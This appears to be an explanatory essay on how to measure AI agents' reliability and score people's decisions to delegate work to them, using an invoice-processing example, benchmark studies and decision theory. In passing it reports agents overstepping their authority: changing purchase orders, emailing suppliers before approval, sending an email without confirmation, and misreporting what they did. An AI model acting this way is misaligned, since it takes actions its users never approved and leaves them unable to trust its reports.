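Suppose an auditor gives the invoice agent 100 practice invoices. It schedules the right amount for 92 of them. For 4 of those 92, it also changes a purchase order it should have left alone, and for another 3 it emails the supplier before anyone has approved the payment. Its reliability is 92% if only the amount matters, 88% if side effects count too, and 85% by the full definition.

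Automatic tests often check only the outcome. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, AI models fix bugs in real software, and a fix passes if the software then works. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers of such software rejected half of the fixes that passed because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

The third condition, acceptable conduct, is the hardest to write down. Mittal and colleagues sorted users' complaints about agents' conduct into 23 categories, which include exceeding their authority, misreporting what they did, and using up time and money without making progress. They left out cases in which the agent wasn't capable of the task. Their first list, based on 120 Reddit posts, missed six of the categories, which they found only by using a language model to search thousands more posts. An auditor who lists unacceptable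 conduct from imagination will probably miss some too.

Users' impressions can't supply the missing information, because the 73 experienced users in the same study rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues also cite work by Pochampally's team, which found that users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authority, even when they rated the result a success. A tester should therefore read the record of what the agent did as well as its output.

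### Ten runs and an interval

The simplest estimate of reliability is the share of runs that succeed. If the agent succeeds in 9 runs out of 10, the estimate is 0.90, but ten runs leave a lot of doubt. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express that doubt, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of successes, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 9 successes in 10 runs, this is (1.092 ± 0.267) ÷ 1.384, or about 0.60 to 0.98. The agent might fail two times in five or one time in fifty. The cruder formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.71 to 1.09, and no probability can exceed 1.

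| Successes | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 189 of 189 | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

The last row matters for work like payments. To have good evidence that the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, the worker needs 189 runs without a failure.

The formula holds only if the runs are independent. Ten runs on the same invoice may all succeed because that invoice is easy, so their success is weak evidence about the next invoice. Her company's old invoices would make a better test, because there are thousands of them and somebody already knows what each supplier was owed. The agent would have to work on a copy of the accounts, with payments and emails switched off and the original payments hidden.

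### Which tasks are similar enough

Every reliability figure is an average over some class of tasks, and a single task can be much easier or harder than the average. The invoice agent correctly matches 998 of 1,000 invoices and correctly settles 31 of 40 mismatches. In a month with 300 invoices and 40 mismatches, it gets about 97% of its decisions right. That average is below its accuracy at matching (99.8%) and far above its accuracy at settling mismatches (78%).

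METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The agent succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third, and its results on the rest varied from run to run. METR runs each task six times, so "always" is approximate. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six runs about half the time.

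A narrower class gives a more relevant estimate, but from fewer runs. For example, one supplier may always be in dispute with the company but have sent only four invoices last year. Even if the agent processed all four correctly, the interval for its success rate is 0.51 to 1.00. The worker must also be able to recognise the class before she delegates. She can sort invoices by supplier, amount or whether they differ from the order, but not by whether the agent will misread them.

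An agent's reliability also depends on whether it is measured per invoice or per month. If an agent matches 99.8% of invoices correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all of a month's 300 invoices right in only 55% of months (0.998³⁰⁰).

### Editing a document and undoing the edit

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), the largest test of delegated office work, shows how much averages can mislead. It tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers and music notation.

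The researchers paired every edit with one that reverses it, so they didn't have to write reference answers. For example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then in a fresh session merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Software for each field compares the content of the two versions, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe lowers the score, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, 20 edits in all, with each trip starting from the previous one's output.

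| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |

Large failures, which are losses of at least 10 points in one round trip, caused about 80% of all the damage. The typical document survived several round trips almost intact and then lost a lot in one, rather than decaying a little with every edit. A user who inspects the first few results and finds them perfect therefore has less evidence about later results than it seems.

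The last column can be converted into a probability of success, which the content score does not measure. If success means getting through all 20 edits without a large failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reliability was 62% and GPT-5.4's was 45%. These figures would be lower for a company that also couldn't tolerate small errors.

Reliability varied more between fields than between the leading models. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for delegated work in a field if it preserved at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Seventeen of the 19 models met this standard for Python programs, but even the best model met it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

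Performance on short tasks also predicted performance on long ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Assuming that losses compound at a steady rate doesn't work either. At its initial rate of loss, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have ended at 72%, but it ended at 81%. Document length also mattered. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) but 60% of those with 10,000.

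Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the test as a diagnostic tool, "not a measure of overall model capability, task success, or user outcomes". Commercial products often include checks on their output and tools made for a particular field. The researchers tried only a basic set of tools, which lowered the scores of the four models they gave it to. The test covers only text documents and edits that can be reversed. Each instruction was also complete, and Laban and colleagues expect that the vaguer requests people make in practice would lead to more damage.

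Restoring the original ledger doesn't prove that the first edit was right. A model could file a hotel bill under office supplies and still merge the files back into the original ledger, but the user who asked for expenses by category would have had the wrong totals.

### The length of task an agent completes half the time

METR expresses a model's reliability as a *time horizon*. The 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is likely to complete half the time. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do its tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the professionals took.

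People often take an eight-hour horizon to mean that they can hand over anything shorter than eight hours. One of the method's designers, writing for METR (2026), warns against this, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 96 minutes. Then *b* is 0.86, and the curve reaches 98% only for tasks of about five minutes. Such a figure is no more than an indication, because METR's data are too thin at the top of the curve. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks of each length.

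The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. The kind of work matters more. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in a January 2026 note it estimated that time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for those tasks. An invoice agent that clicks through accounting software built for people may be much closer to operating a computer by sight.

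Work inside companies may also be harder than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) projected horizons at 80% success from benchmark scores and compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google had reported for their own work. The projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

The horizon of any one model is uncertain even on METR's own tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The trend is more certain, because the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the speed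 at which horizons double by less than 10%.

### Estimates that expire

That speed has increased. In METR's first measurements, horizons doubled about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a November news report on METR's latest update, gives a doubling time of four months, or an eightfold increase in a year.

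In the example above, the agent completes an eight-hour task half the time. If its horizon doubles every four months and the curve keeps its shape, it will complete the same task 64% of the time four months later and 86% of the time after a year. A user who was right to do that task herself in January could be under-relying on the agent if she still does it herself in December. Specialists' expectations fall behind too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra already considered that forecast "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

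Some estimates of an agent's reliability stay accurate for longer. Newsroom America also reports that METR found models weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Agents are likely to improve quickly at matching invoices, which has checkable answers, but may not improve as quickly at deciding how firmly to write to a supplier.

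A newer model isn't always better at a particular job. In Microsoft's test, GPT-5 did better than the older GPT-4.1 after two edits but had preserved slightly less after 20. The worker's company would do better to keep a fixed set of old invoices and mismatches, run the agent on them whenever the model changes, and label every estimate with the date and model version.

### Asking for a probability before the work starts

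An estimate of the agent's reliability can show that delegating a task wasn't worth the risk, but not why the user delegated it. She might have overestimated the agent, or known how reliable it was and taken the risk anyway. To tell these apart, a researcher can ask her before she delegates, "How likely is the agent to complete this task successfully?" Her answer must use the same definition of success as the test used to estimate the agent's reliability. A probability gives more information than the yes-or-no answers that He and colleagues used to score trust in a plan and its execution.

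Researchers judge such forecasts in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely the forecasts match how often the agent succeeds. If a calibrated user gives each of a set of tasks a 70% chance of success, the agent succeeds on about 70% of them. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. One measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half; guessing gives 0.5.

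The *Brier score* reflects both. It is the average of (forecast − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 70. Sixty of the tasks are routine, and it succeeds on 54 of those. The other 40 are awkward, and it succeeds on 16. Three users make forecasts:

| | Routine tasks | Awkward tasks | Discrimination | Brier score |
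|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| User B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| User C | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

User A forecasts a 0.7 chance of success for every task and is perfectly calibrated, since 70 of the 100 tasks succeed. Each success adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each failure adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average squared error of 0.21. But the forecasts don't help A choose between tasks. Because they are all the same, A will judge either all 100 tasks worth delegating or none of them, whatever level of reliability makes delegation worthwhile.

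User C is overconfident about every task but still gets a better score than A, because C knows which tasks are riskier. Splitting the score into parts shows this. Always forecasting the overall success rate gives a score of 0.21. Telling the two kinds of task apart lowers that by 0.06 for both B and C, and C's overconfidence adds back 0.04. C needs to lower the forecasts, while A needs to learn what makes a task awkward, which is much harder to teach.

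The Brier score also rewards honesty. If A believes 0.7 but says 0.9 to seem enthusiastic, A's expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25.

The Brier score works less well for very reliable agents. Suppose a worker says there is a 99% chance that the agent will match an invoice correctly, when the true figure is 99.8%. She expects five times as many errors as there will be, yet her expected score is 0.0021, compared with 0.0020 if she had given the correct figure. Where mistakes are rare and expensive, it is more useful to ask how many errors she expects in 1,000 invoices and compare that number with the agent's record.

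A score also needs many forecasts. Over 12 monthly payment runs, chance would typically move A's score by about 0.05 in either direction, almost as much as the gap between A and B. A researcher could instead compare a single forecast with the agent's tested reliability. A forecast of 0.7 is clearly too low if the agent succeeded in 90 test runs out of 100, but if it succeeded in 9 out of 10, the forecast is inside the interval and the researcher can't conclude that it is too low.

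### How far beliefs move after a success or a failure

People's forecasts depend on how they learn from what the agent does. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tracked this learning answer by answer in an experiment with 240 American adults, who worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks in varying order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day's travel, and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

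Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and said how likely the AI was to be right next time.

To work out how far a belief should move, the researchers first asked what each participant would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Suppose someone starts at 60% and says she would go up to 64% or down to 55%. She is reasoning as if she had already seen ten answers, six of them correct, since 7/11 is about 64% and 6/11 is about 55%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then determines each later change in her belief. If nine of the next ten answers are correct, she should reach 15/20, or 75%.

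Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required (a ratio of 0.52, and between 0.47 and 0.49 in other versions of the analysis). Someone who moved half as far in the example would end at about 67%, even if the AI's true accuracy were 90%. The real shortfall may be smaller, because the benchmark depends on answers to hypothetical questions, which many people find confusing, and random error in a benchmark makes people seem less responsive to it than they are.

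Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. A participant who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI than another participant began the next about 3 points more confident. The researchers treat any carry-over as a mistake, because the assistant's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on another. But participants had no way of knowing that, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. Carry-over is still risky when an agent's skills are uneven. The invoice worker sees hundreds of correct matches and few mismatches, so her confidence in the agent's matching could easily carry over to its handling of mismatches, which is poor.

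People who thought the AI more accurate delegated more, but the effect was weaker than the researchers' phrase "dominant driver" suggests. Their estimates imply that raising a person's belief about the AI's accuracy from 50% to 90% roughly doubles the odds of delegating, so someone who had delegated half the time would do so about two-thirds of the time. With that belief held constant, the same rise in people's confidence in their own ability would cut the odds of delegating by almost half.

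In all of these studies, participants decided whether to delegate one separate question at a time. In a workflow, the user has to predict how the agent will do over a chain of steps, where one bad match makes the payment wrong. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, even when they hadn't delegated the question. The worker learns about a wrong payment weeks later, if a supplier complains, and she learns nothing about the agent from the invoices she matches by hand. If she stopped delegating the matching after one error last spring, she won't see any later successes that could change her mind.

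The assistant's accuracy also stayed fixed, while a real agent's accuracy changes with each new model. The worker sees only four payment runs in four months, and in that time the best agents may become able to complete tasks twice as long. If she learns half as fast as she should, her expectations will probably be based on an agent that her company no longer uses.

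## Scoring the decision to delegate

Whether the invoice worker should use her agent depends on how reliable it is, how well she would do the job herself, how much time the agent saves her and how much harm a mistake would do. Decision theory combines the last three into a threshold, and she should delegate if the agent's reliability is above it.

### The threshold for delegating

Let *p* be the probability that the agent completes the task successfully, and *q* the probability that the user would. A success is worth V and a failure loses L. Delegating costs c_A, which includes the time spent writing instructions, and doing the task oneself costs c_H. All four amounts must be in the same unit, such as pounds. The expected payoffs are then

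delegating: *p*V − (1 − *p*)L − c_A

doing it oneself: *q*V − (1 − *q*)L − c_H

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (*p* − *q*)(V + L) − (c_A − c_H). Delegating is better when this is positive, so the rule is

delegate when *p* > *q* + (c_A − c_H)/(V + L)

If both options take the same time, the user should delegate only when the agent is more reliable than she is. Delegating usually takes less time, which makes the fraction negative, so she can sensibly delegate to an agent somewhat less reliable than herself. The larger V + L, the difference in value between a success and a failure, the smaller the gap in reliability that a given time saving can justify.

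Suppose the worker has a batch of mismatches to settle, and success is worth £100. By herself, she would succeed 95% of the time and use £60 worth of her time, while the agent succeeds 85% of the time and costs her £10.

| | A failure loses £300 | A failure loses £1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for *p* | 0.825 | 0.925 |
| Expected payoff of delegating | 30 | −210 |
| Expected payoff of doing it herself | 20 | −60 |
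| Better choice | Delegate | Do it herself |
| Regret of the other choice | 10 | 150 |

Regret here means the expected payoff lost by choosing the worse option. If she does the £300 job herself, she under-relies on the agent at a cost of £10. If she delegates the £1,900 job, she over-relies on it at a cost of £150. (Both payoffs for the £1,900 job are negative, so she would rather leave it undone, but the suppliers have to be paid.)

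The regret doesn't depend on how the job turns out. If she delegates the £1,900 job, the agent will still succeed 85% of the time, so the decision will usually look fine afterwards.

### Delegating and then checking

The worker can also delegate the job and inspect the result before it takes effect. Suppose a check costs £20 and catches a share *h* of the agent's failures. She discards any failure she catches, so it costs her no L but earns no V. The expected payoff is

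*p*V − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)L − c_A − 20

For the £1,900 job, the payoff of delegating with a check is −87.5 if she catches half the failures and 26.5 if she catches nine in ten. Doing the job herself has a payoff of −60, so delegating with a check is better only if she catches at least 60% of failures. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 39% of silent defects, so at their rate she would do better to do the job herself. For the £300 job, a check that catches half the failures raises the payoff of delegating only from 30 to 32.5.

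The formula leaves out false alarms. If the worker also discarded a third of the agent's sound work, she would lose about £28 more on average, which would turn the payoff of £26.50 negative.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a more detailed model in which workers choose how carefully to check and redo the task themselves when they find an error. This model suits invoices better, since a supplier still needs to be paid after the worker rejects the agent's attempt. It also lowers the payoff of careful checking in the example from 26.5 to 18.4, because each job the worker redoes has an expected payoff of −60.

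They prove that, under the model's assumptions, the best policy is always to do the work by hand, delegate it without checking or delegate it with checking, and never a mixture. A tiny change in ability can therefore change behaviour completely. In the simpler version above, a worker whose catch rate rises from 59% to 60% should switch from doing every £1,900 job herself to delegating them all. An auditor who sees this switch in the logs shouldn't assume she has become careless.

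The model also separates the worker's stakes from her employer's. Suppose a failure costs the worker the equivalent of £300 and the company £1,900, and the other figures are the same for both. Delegating is then right for her and wrong for the company, so a better agent can leave the company worse off. If the agent succeeded only 80% of the time, she would do the job herself, and the company's payoff would be −60. At 85%, she delegates, and the company's payoff falls to −210. Huang and colleagues find the same effect in their model, mainly among workers who are poor at finding errors. Whoever scores a delegation therefore needs to specify whose losses they are counting.

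Users can check an agent's work before it finishes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel. When a result was wrong, people typically went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. The researchers built a model that places checks along the way to minimise the expected total time, since each check takes time but limits how much the agent may have to redo. In a test with 48 people, these checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The model counts only time, but the invoice worker needs a check before the payments and emails go out, even if it slows her down.

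### Delegating too much, or delegating the wrong tasks

An auditor can add up the regret from each decision over many tasks, but the total doesn't show what the user should change. To resolve the contradiction in the outcome standard, Guo and colleagues developed a way to divide this total. Their framework is for advice, where a person has their own answer, sees the AI's and picks one.

The *reliance level* is in effect the switch fraction. To judge it, the researchers calculate three payoffs for an ideal decision-maker. The *rational baseline* is the payoff from always following the AI or from never following it, whichever is higher. The *rational benchmark* is the payoff from choosing case by case, making the best use of everything the person could see. The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best payoff from choosing case by case while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

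The person's shortfall then has two parts:

- *Reliance loss* is the rational benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark. It comes from following the AI too often or too seldom.
- *Discrimination loss* is the mis-reliant benchmark minus the person's own payoff. It comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

Both are divided by the difference between the rational benchmark and the rational baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

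Guo and colleagues don't apply this to delegation, but it can be adapted by counting the share of all tasks that the user delegates instead of the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI. Take the agent from the previous section, which succeeds on 90% of 60 routine tasks and 40% of 40 awkward ones. Suppose a failure loses £300 and the other figures are as before, with the user 95% reliable on both kinds. The expected payoff of delegating is 50 for a routine task and −150 for an awkward one, compared with 20 for doing either by hand. The ideal user delegates the 60 routine tasks and earns 3,800. Doing everything by hand earns 2,000 and delegating everything loses 3,000, so the baseline is 2,000 and the gap is 1,800. Here are three users who fall short of the ideal:

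| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks delegated | 50 | 30 | 55 |
| Awkward tasks delegated | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Expected payoff | 1,800 | 2,900 | −600 |
| Best payoff from delegating that many | 3,800 | 2,900 | 400 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.11 | 0 | 0.56 |

User A delegates the right number of tasks, but ten of them are the wrong tasks, and A would have earned more by doing everything by hand. Measuring only how much work A handed over would miss this problem. B delegates only suitable tasks but needs to delegate more of them. C has both problems. A loss above 1 means that the user lost more through mistakes than the whole gain available from choosing well.

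The two losses can also differ in real data. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, some participants saw the AI's prediction with a heatmap explaining it, and others saw it with a statement of the AI's accuracy. Guo and colleagues found similar reliance loss in both groups but less discrimination loss in the group told the accuracy.

The split depends on what the user could have known. If nobody, including the ideal user, can tell routine tasks from awkward ones before starting, the best policy is to do everything by hand, because the agent's 70% reliability on the mixture is below the 82.5% threshold. The benchmark then equals the baseline, so calculating either loss would mean dividing by zero. An auditor would have to report the shortfall in pounds instead, and A's mistake would be delegating any tasks at all.

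### What an auditor would have to supply

Experiments on advice provide most of the information the framework requires. Researchers have both the participant's answer and the AI's for every case, and the payment for a correct answer sets the payoff, so they can calculate what the participant would have earned by using either answer.

Scoring a decision to delegate requires comparing how the worker and the agent would each have done the job, but normally only one of them does it. Her company can find out fairly cheaply how the agent would have done on the jobs she kept by running it on copies of them. To find out how she would have done on the jobs she wanted to delegate, she would have to do a random sample of them herself. The auditor also needs a list of every job she could have delegated, the value and cost of each, and a record of the information available to her when she chose.

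Huang and colleagues use paired records from medicine, a set of X-ray readings in which the same clinicians read the same cases with and without an AI's output. Working alone, one clinician got every finding right in 17 of 38 cases and took 173 seconds a case. With the AI, the same clinician got 15 cases right and took 117 seconds a case. The AI alone got 14 right. At those rates, using the AI was worthwhile only if the difference between a right and a wrong reading was worth less than about 18 minutes of the clinician's time. Huang and colleagues also infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on the one extra case the clinician and AI got right together compared with the AI alone. They present the calculation to illustrate how to fit the model, not to test it.

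The auditor must also decide how finely to sort the jobs. Guo and colleagues faced this problem with hotel reviews, because no two are alike. If every review is its own category, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows the right answer in advance, which sets the benchmark too high. The researchers treat that benchmark as an upper limit and get a lower figure by grouping similar reviews. For invoices, the auditor should form groups using only what the worker could see beforehand.

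### Quiz teams that could silence their AI

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation and advice among the same people. In 24 quiz matches, 23 experienced players in nine teams competed alongside AI teammates picked from 16 agents. The scoring method is still current, although the agents' accuracy is out of date because they ran on models such as GPT-4.1.

In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question whose clues got easier, and any human or AI could buzz in to answer. A correct answer earned the team ten points. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost the team five points and barred it from answering that question again. Between questions, a team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. Leaving an AI unmuted was a form of delegation, because the AI could then answer for the team without anyone seeing the answer first.

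In the other part of the game, the AIs gave advice. The human players agreed on an answer, saw their two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

The paper counts 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. But the 387 are responses to the buzzer questions, and teams decided to mute an AI only about 150 times. Many of the 387 may therefore reflect a setting that a team left unchanged without thinking about it.

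To score the muting decisions, the researchers estimated how many points each team would have earned if it had left the AI on or muted it earlier. They compared this with an "oracle" that knew every question and AI answer in advance. Eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on throughout, and the teams captured 79% of the gain the oracle could have achieved. But only 9% of mutes came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early.

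Teams mistimed 91% of their mutes but still got most of the available points, so many of the mistakes must have lost them few points. This is a good reason to score delegation by payoff instead of counting errors. The late mutes may not even have been mistakes. Teams began with no information about the AIs and learned which ones were unreliable by watching them fail, so a sensible team would usually mute later than the oracle. A fairer comparison would be an ideal team that had seen only what the real team had seen, as in Guo's framework. The real teams would probably score above 79% against it.

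The estimates also lack part of *q*, because when an AI buzzed early and got the question wrong, nobody could know whether a human teammate would have got it right. The AIs were wrong in 29.4% of their buzzes and humans in 20.0%, but that difference alone doesn't justify muting. An AI that is right 70.6% of the time earns about 5.6 points per buzz, which helps the team unless its human players would have earned more from the same question. The timing figures are also inconsistent. The early mutes came 9.8 questions too soon on average, so the average across all mutes could be at most 1.8 questions early, but the paper gives 3.4.

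The researchers scored the players' use of advice by counting errors. When the players were wrong and an AI had the right answer, they kept their own answer 3.9% of the time. When they were right and at least one AI was wrong, they switched 1.7% of the time. (Gor and colleagues' July 2026 version gives 3.7% and 1.5%.) The players did much worse when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other had the right one, keeping the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%).

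Teams therefore mostly let an AI answer for them for too long, but they were more likely to reject its good advice than to accept its bad advice. One possible reason for the difference is that muting an AI takes action, while leaving it on takes none. Another is that players could compare advice with what they knew, but could judge an AI's buzzing only from its past answers. The sizes of the errors can't be compared, because the 79% is a share of points, while the 3.9% is calculated with every error weighted equally. A muted AI still gave advice, so a team could refuse to delegate to it and still rely on its knowledge.

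### Choices in a log and regret in a comment

In everyday use, people do some tasks themselves and ask an agent to do others. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) recorded such choices as 73 students did 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and users. One group used only the site's pages and forms, a second could also ask a chat assistant to do the tasks, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

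Students with access to the assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages for each task that involved deleting something, about the same as for looking something up, and 0.25 for each update. These differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected people to avoid the assistant for riskier tasks, such as deleting a user. Around half of the variation in the number of messages was between people, whatever the task.

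That seems reasonable given the threshold. Deleting the wrong user from a test website harms nobody, so L was close to zero for every task. The assistant also didn't save measurable time. Tasks took an average of 47 seconds in the group told to use it, 48 in the group without it and 52 in the group that could choose. If delegating takes as much time and effort as doing the task, the threshold is *q*, and students who made few mistakes had good reason to do the work themselves. The assistant did save clicks, with about 6 a task in the group told to use it compared with 10 in the group without it, which may matter more to some people than to others.

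Counting messages is also a crude way to measure delegation. A student who needs three messages to get one post deleted is counted as relying on the assistant three times as much as a student who needs one. Dizon and colleagues acknowledge that the count can't separate careful use from casual use. Their software ended each task when the right request reached the site's server, whether a form or the assistant had sent it. Scoring each task by whether the form or the assistant sent that request would give one clear decision per task.

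Neither kind of log records how people feel about having delegated. *Assistant or Actor?* asked 20 computer-science students to rate an agent called OpenClaw on five everyday tasks. One was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing the student first. Students rated their wish to approve the agent's actions at 4.65 out of 5 for this task, compared with 2.85 or less for the other four. All 20 mentioned the missing confirmation as a risk, including one who had told the agent to send the email once it was written. The researchers call it *delegation regret* when users accept that the agent did the work well but wish it had asked before acting.

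Felt regret and computed regret sometimes agree. Reading an email takes seconds and nobody can unsend it, so the best option was probably to delegate with a check, which the agent didn't allow. The students' discomfort then reflects a real expected loss, although the agent's design caused that loss. Felt and computed regret can also differ. A worker who delegates the £1,900 job may feel no regret if it goes well, although her computed regret is 150, and one who delegates the £300 job may feel terrible if it goes badly, even though her computed regret is zero.

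Computed regret also leaves out the wish to be asked, unless the analyst gives that wish a value. The study doesn't provide one, because the researchers identified regret from written comments and never asked students to rate it. The email also got the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so some of the discomfort may have been about the email's quality.

### When the figures are missing or disputed

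Few people have the numbers that the threshold requires. Many don't know how good they are at a task, which makes *q* hard to set. In classification experiments, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*) found that people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to hand to people, but not when people chose which to hand to the AI. Another version of the paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, reports that dislike of algorithms didn't explain this, and that people tried hard to follow the delegation strategy they were given. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024) summarises the finding as a lack of "meta-knowledge", or knowing what one knows.

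An auditor can often reach a verdict without exact figures. In the main example, the agent is 10 percentage points less reliable than the worker and saves her £50, so the two options break even when V + L is £500. With V at £100, the auditor needs to know only whether a failure would cost more or less than £400. A rough estimate of the worker's reliability, *q*, is also enough, because both verdicts in the example hold for any *q* from 0.90 to 0.97. At 0.98, she should do the £300 job herself, but she would gain only £2 by doing so. If the verdict changes within the plausible range, the auditor cannot tell whether she relied on the agent too much.

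Uncertainty about the agent's reliability works in a similar way. Suppose the figure of 85% comes from 100 test runs, which gives a 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.91. The threshold for the £1,900 job is 0.925, above the whole interval, so delegating that job was a mistake. The threshold for the £300 job is 0.825, inside the interval, so we can't tell from the tests whether she should have delegated it.

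Unlike the decision alone, a user's forecast of how well the agent will do can show whether a bad decision came from a mistaken belief about the agent. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the link between belief and delegation was strongest for grammar questions and weakest for questions about pictures, which people usually delegated anyway.

When *p* is uncertain, scoring each task separately ignores what the user learns from delegating. Giving a cheap job to an untried agent may cost her a few pounds and teach her something worth much more, but the rule counts it as a mistake. A fair score would include the value of what she learned, at least for the first few jobs.

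The user may also be unsure what the agent is trying to achieve. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a choice made under uncertainty about both an agent's ability and its values. It finds that to be willing to delegate every decision to an agent, a user must trust its beliefs completely if its values match hers, and the two must be near-perfectly aligned if they don't. Few agents could meet that standard, which is another reason to ask whether a user should delegate a particular task instead of whether she should trust the agent in general.

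Some users care about more than the expected payoff, and the rule can include some of these preferences in the costs. If the worker enjoys closing the books enough to value it at more than £10, doing the £300 job herself is no longer a mistake. Many people who want the final say can have it by delegating with a check. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues asked people what they would pay to have each task automated, which suggests one way to put a price on such preferences. The median for a one-off service was $10, and 28.8% of answers were zero. These answers reflect both the wish to be rid of a task and trust in the agent, so they can't be used directly as c_H.

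An auditor can also excuse any decision by adding preferences afterwards. If the auditor takes the worker's refusal to delegate as proof that she enjoys the work, no refusal can count as under-reliance. The worker therefore has to state her preference before anyone scores the decision.

The other figures need the same protection. The rule doesn't use the result of the job, but an auditor who has just seen a payment go wrong may well overestimate L and underestimate *p*. The worker can prevent this by recording her estimates when she delegates. The auditor can then score her decision on the evidence available at the time, and add the failure to the agent's record for next month.
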